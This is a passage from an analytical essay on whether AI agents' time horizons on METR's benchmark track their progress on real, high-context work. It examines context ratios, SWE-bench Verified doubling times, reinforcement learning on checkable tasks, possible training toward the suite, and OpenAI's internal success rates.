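The argument works only if k is the same for every agent and task length. When a condition lowers all agents' log-odds of success by the same amount, k is the same for all of them only if their slopes are equal. In METR's tests, a single shared slope predicted results on unseen task families better than separate slopes did, so equal slopes seem a reasonable assumption for METR's own suite.

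Kwa and colleagues found little evidence of slower growth on somewhat more realistic tasks, including when they compared messier tasks with tidier ones. But they couldn't rule out meaningfully slower growth on the tasks that agents would have to do to automate software engineering jobs, and they don't claim to have shown that k is constant. Their forecast for one-month horizons leaves out both this possibility and possible changes in the trend, which together account for most of their uncertainty.

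### When the context ratio depends on task length

Dividing an agent's horizon by the context ratio converts it from outsiders' time to insiders' time. If the ratio is larger for longer tasks, the penalty grows as agents improve. Suppose a task that takes outsiders a time t has a context ratio of c × t^γ, where c and γ are constants. Then:

insiders' time = t ÷ (c × t^γ) = t^(1−γ) ÷ c

The same formula converts an agent's horizon, so the logarithm of its horizon in insiders' time is (1 − γ) ln h − ln c. The constant c only moves the trend line down, but the factor 1 − γ makes it less steep:

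doubling time in insiders' time = D ÷ (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.25, a doubling time of 3.6 months becomes 4.8 months. The ratio doesn't have to change dramatically for this to happen. If it were 2 for an eight-hour task, it would be about 3.6 for an 80-hour one. Over two years, though, horizons would grow 32-fold in insiders' time, compared with about 100-fold in outsiders' time. The delay would also grow with each milestone.

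If the ratio instead shrinks with task length t, in proportion to t^(−γ), the doubling time falls from D to D ÷ (1 + γ). With γ = 0.25, a doubling time of 3.6 months becomes 2.9 months.

The few timings that exist suggest a shrinking ratio, at least for tasks of up to a few hours. If the ratio shrinks because outsiders need a fixed 75 minutes to learn the project, as in the earlier illustration, the faster growth wouldn't last. An agent's horizon would triple in insiders' time, from 75 minutes to 225, when it rose from 2.5 to 5 hours in outsiders' time, but would almost exactly double when it rose from 40 to 80 hours.

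For agents with horizons of about a work week, then, an hour or two of start-up time no longer matters much. The ratio could grow again for longer projects if they depend on knowledge that takes weeks to acquire. Nobody has timed insiders and outsiders on tasks of that length, so we don't know whether γ is positive or negative where it now matters most.

Growth in time horizons need not follow a power law either. Nguyen and Fithian found a range of task lengths in METR's suite over which difficulty rises slowly. If high-context work has a similar range at different lengths, the same steadily improving agents would show faster growth at different times on the two kinds of work.

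### The faster trend on SWE-bench Verified

The choice of human times can matter a lot. For example, when Kwa and colleagues applied their method to published SWE-bench Verified scores for models from late 2023 through 2024, they found that horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's suite.

The human times on SWE-bench Verified are estimated for people somewhat familiar with the code, so they are closer to insiders' times. Kwa and colleagues found that these estimates fall furthest below contractors' times on the easiest fixes. Weaker models mostly solve easy fixes, so their horizons are shorter than they would be if measured with contractors' times. This makes later growth look faster, which Kwa and colleagues suggest as a possible reason for the 70-day doubling time.

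The six fixes that METR had contractors attempt allow a rough check of this explanation. The annotators' estimates rise from 3.9 minutes for the short fixes to 120 minutes for the long ones, which is 4.9 doublings. Contractors' times rise from 32.9 to 131.6 minutes, which is only two doublings. An agent whose horizon doubled every 143 days in contractors' time would therefore double it every 58 days in annotators' time. If the short fixes take a prepared engineer 15 minutes rather than 3.9, the doubling time would be 95 days. The observed doubling time of 70 days falls between the two.

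So the different human times could explain the whole difference, though six fixes are a very small sample. Other causes are also plausible, since SWE-bench Verified is a standard benchmark that developers want to do well on, and the models may have seen some of the solutions in training.

If METR's explanation is right, the annotators' estimates spread the tasks over a wider range of times than people actually need, which would make the same improvement look faster. The 70-day figure then doesn't mean that agents were improving twice as fast on real code as on METR's tasks. Errors in time estimates affect METR's suite less because its tasks span a much wider range of human times.

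### When newer models have a different penalty

The doubling time on real work can also differ if the penalty changes from one generation of models to the next. If the penalty itself doubles every P months, horizons on real work double more slowly:

1 ÷ (doubling time on real work) = 1 ÷ D − 1 ÷ P

If D is 3.6 months and the penalty doubles once a year, horizons on real work double every 5.1 months. If the penalty doubled every 3.6 months, they wouldn't grow at all.

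In METR's maintainer study, the penalty for human review ranged from about twofold to 20-fold across five models. These results are too few and too varied to show whether the penalty is growing.

The strongest reason to expect a growing penalty is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the result. Newsroom America credits reinforcement learning with driving the gains in coding and mathematics. METR's tasks are scored automatically, so this training may improve performance on them more than it improves performance on real work.

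For example, a 3.6-month doubling time at a slope of 0.86 means that an agent's log-odds of success on a given task rise by about 2 a year. If only half of that gain carried over to work that programs can't check, the doubling time there would be 7.2 months. Horizons would grow tenfold a year on METR's tasks and about threefold on the other work, so the ratio between them would roughly triple every year.

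*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) offers one piece of evidence against a large effect. There had been good arguments that much more reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress in 2025, especially on easily checked programming tasks, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. METR estimated the horizon of GPT-5, released that month, at two hours and 17 minutes. ryan_greenblatt estimates that the doubling time shortened from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135 days in 2025, without any very large jump.

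This counts against the idea that developers can quickly get much longer horizons with more training on checkable tasks. It is weaker evidence on whether progress on those tasks is gradually diverging from progress on other work. If half of each year's gains failed to carry over to other work, METR's plot would still show smooth growth, because it includes only the tasks that benefit in full. Growth has also sped up since that post, and METR later used its revised suite to estimate GPT-5's horizon at 3 hours 34 minutes, much closer to the eight hours that hadn't been reached.

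Growth in other fields would be better evidence, but that evidence is mixed. METR found that time horizons grew rapidly in computer use and much more slowly in driving.

The faster growth could also be temporary. Developers can scale up reinforcement learning very quickly while it is a small part of their spending on computing power, but not once it is a large part. Progress on checkable tasks might then slow, and the gap with other work would stop widening even if training never became better suited to that work. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026 does not yet show such a slowdown.

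### Could developers train toward the suite?

A more specific worry is that developers train their models for METR's tasks. Short descriptions of the HCAST tasks are public, even where the full instructions and solutions are not. A developer could write thousands of similar tasks, or pay a data company to do so, and train a model on them. It might do this without trying to raise its models' time horizons, since cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning problems are useful training material anyway.

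METR has published full instructions and solutions for 34 tasks: one of the 66 shortest, 28 of the 157 from HCAST and all five from RE-Bench. It asks developers not to train on them. Excluding these tasks barely changed most models' horizons, which suggests that memorized answers don't explain the trend.

Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception, but its results on individual tasks are fairly consistent with Anthropic's denial that it trained the model on them. Opus 4.5 failed two of the public HCAST tasks in every run. Opus 4.6 solved one of them in 83% of its runs but never solved the other, although training on the published solutions should have helped with both.

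However, METR's check can't detect training on similar tasks. Such training would raise scores on the private tasks too, so removing the public ones would make little difference. METR could test for it by writing tasks of a kind it has never described in public and comparing models' horizons on those tasks and the existing suite.

Training toward the suite affects the doubling time only if its effect grows from one year's models to the next. If it doubled every model's horizon, the trend line would move up but keep its slope. Suppose instead that it doubled the horizons of this year's models but not last year's. With a measured doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons double 3.3 times in a year. One of those doublings would be due to the training, and the remaining 2.3 would give a true doubling time of 5.1 months. For training to hide a slowdown for several years, developers would have to find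 another boost of this size every year.

Even without such training, the changed mix of tasks in METR's January revision shortened the post-2023 doubling time by about a month. The choice of tasks alone could therefore cause a difference of that size between the trend on METR's tasks and the trend on real work.

### How fast did success grow inside OpenAI?

OpenAI's data on its own researchers give a rough estimate of growth on high-context work. EconoTimes reported that unassisted success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% to 46% in the seven months from March to October 2026.

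The rate rose from −1.21 to −0.16 in log-odds, a gain of 1.05. Dividing by a slope of 0.86 gives a gain of 1.22 in the natural logarithm of the horizon, or 1.76 doublings. Over seven months, that is a doubling time of 4.0 months. The same method gives 3.3 months for tasks of four to eight hours, where the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Both are close to the 3.6 months reported for METR's latest tasks.

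But the 0.86 slope comes from METR's suite, where instructions are complete and broken tasks are rare, so it may not hold for OpenAI's work. OpenAI's two bands provide a crude check. The same fit that gave a slope of 0.66 for October gives 1.00 for March.

| Calculation from OpenAI's success rates | Doubling time of 50% horizon | Doubling time of 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Two-to-four-hour tasks, slope of 0.86 | 4.0 months | 4.0 months |
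| Four-to-eight-hour tasks, slope of 0.86 | 3.3 months | 3.3 months |
| Both bands, separate slopes for March and October | 5.0 months | 19 months |
| The same, with 15% instead of 13% for the longer tasks in March | 3.6 months | 4.5 months |

With separate slopes, the 50% horizon grows from 51 minutes to 2.2 hours, but the 80% horizon grows only from about 13 minutes to 16. The flatter slope in October cancels most of the improvement at 80%. This result is fragile, as the last row shows: if the March success rate on longer tasks had been two percentage points higher, the 80% horizon would have doubled about four times as fast.

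These calculations don't account for changes in what researchers delegated. If a third of the gain in log-odds came from choosing more suitable tasks, the 4.0-month doubling time would become 6.0 months. Researchers may instead have delegated harder tasks over time, in which case agents improved faster than the success rates suggest. Researchers did delegate much more, as The Rundown AI reports an elevenfold increase in the time agents ran per researcher. The value of the median researcher's daily agent use also rose 62% between September and October, so OpenAI may have achieved some of the higher success rates by spending more on each task.

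### Is the gap widening?

Naam argues that the gap between real work and the forecasts is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implies. If so, the usual defence of the trend fails, because it assumes that the penalty for real work is constant.

OpenAI's published figures don't show that the gap between benchmark and internal horizons widened much at 50% success. With a 3.6-month doubling time, benchmark horizons would become 3.8 times as long in seven months. By the first three calculations in the table, OpenAI's internal 50% horizon became between 2.6 and 4.4 times as long. Depending on the calculation, the gap widened by almost half or narrowed slightly.

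At 80% success, the calculation with separate slopes supports Naam, since the gap would have roughly tripled. Agents may really be getting better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. For instance, a more capable model won't help much if many short tasks fail because a request is vague or a file is missing. But the tripling depends almost entirely on a slope estimated from two points.

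An estimate for the leading model from any company can also rise faster than OpenAI's internal results because a competitor released a better model. To show that the penalty is growing, Naam would need to compare the same models on benchmarks and on internal work at both dates.

*AI 2027* assumes that growth accelerates, so steady growth on real work would fall further behind its forecast every month, even if benchmark horizons were growing at the same steady rate. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* found that steady and accelerating growth fit METR's results about equally well, so those results don't settle which forecast is right.

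OpenAI could test Naam's claim much more directly by publishing monthly success rates for tasks that take a person less than an hour. Those rates would show how fast the 80% horizon is growing without extrapolating from much longer tasks.
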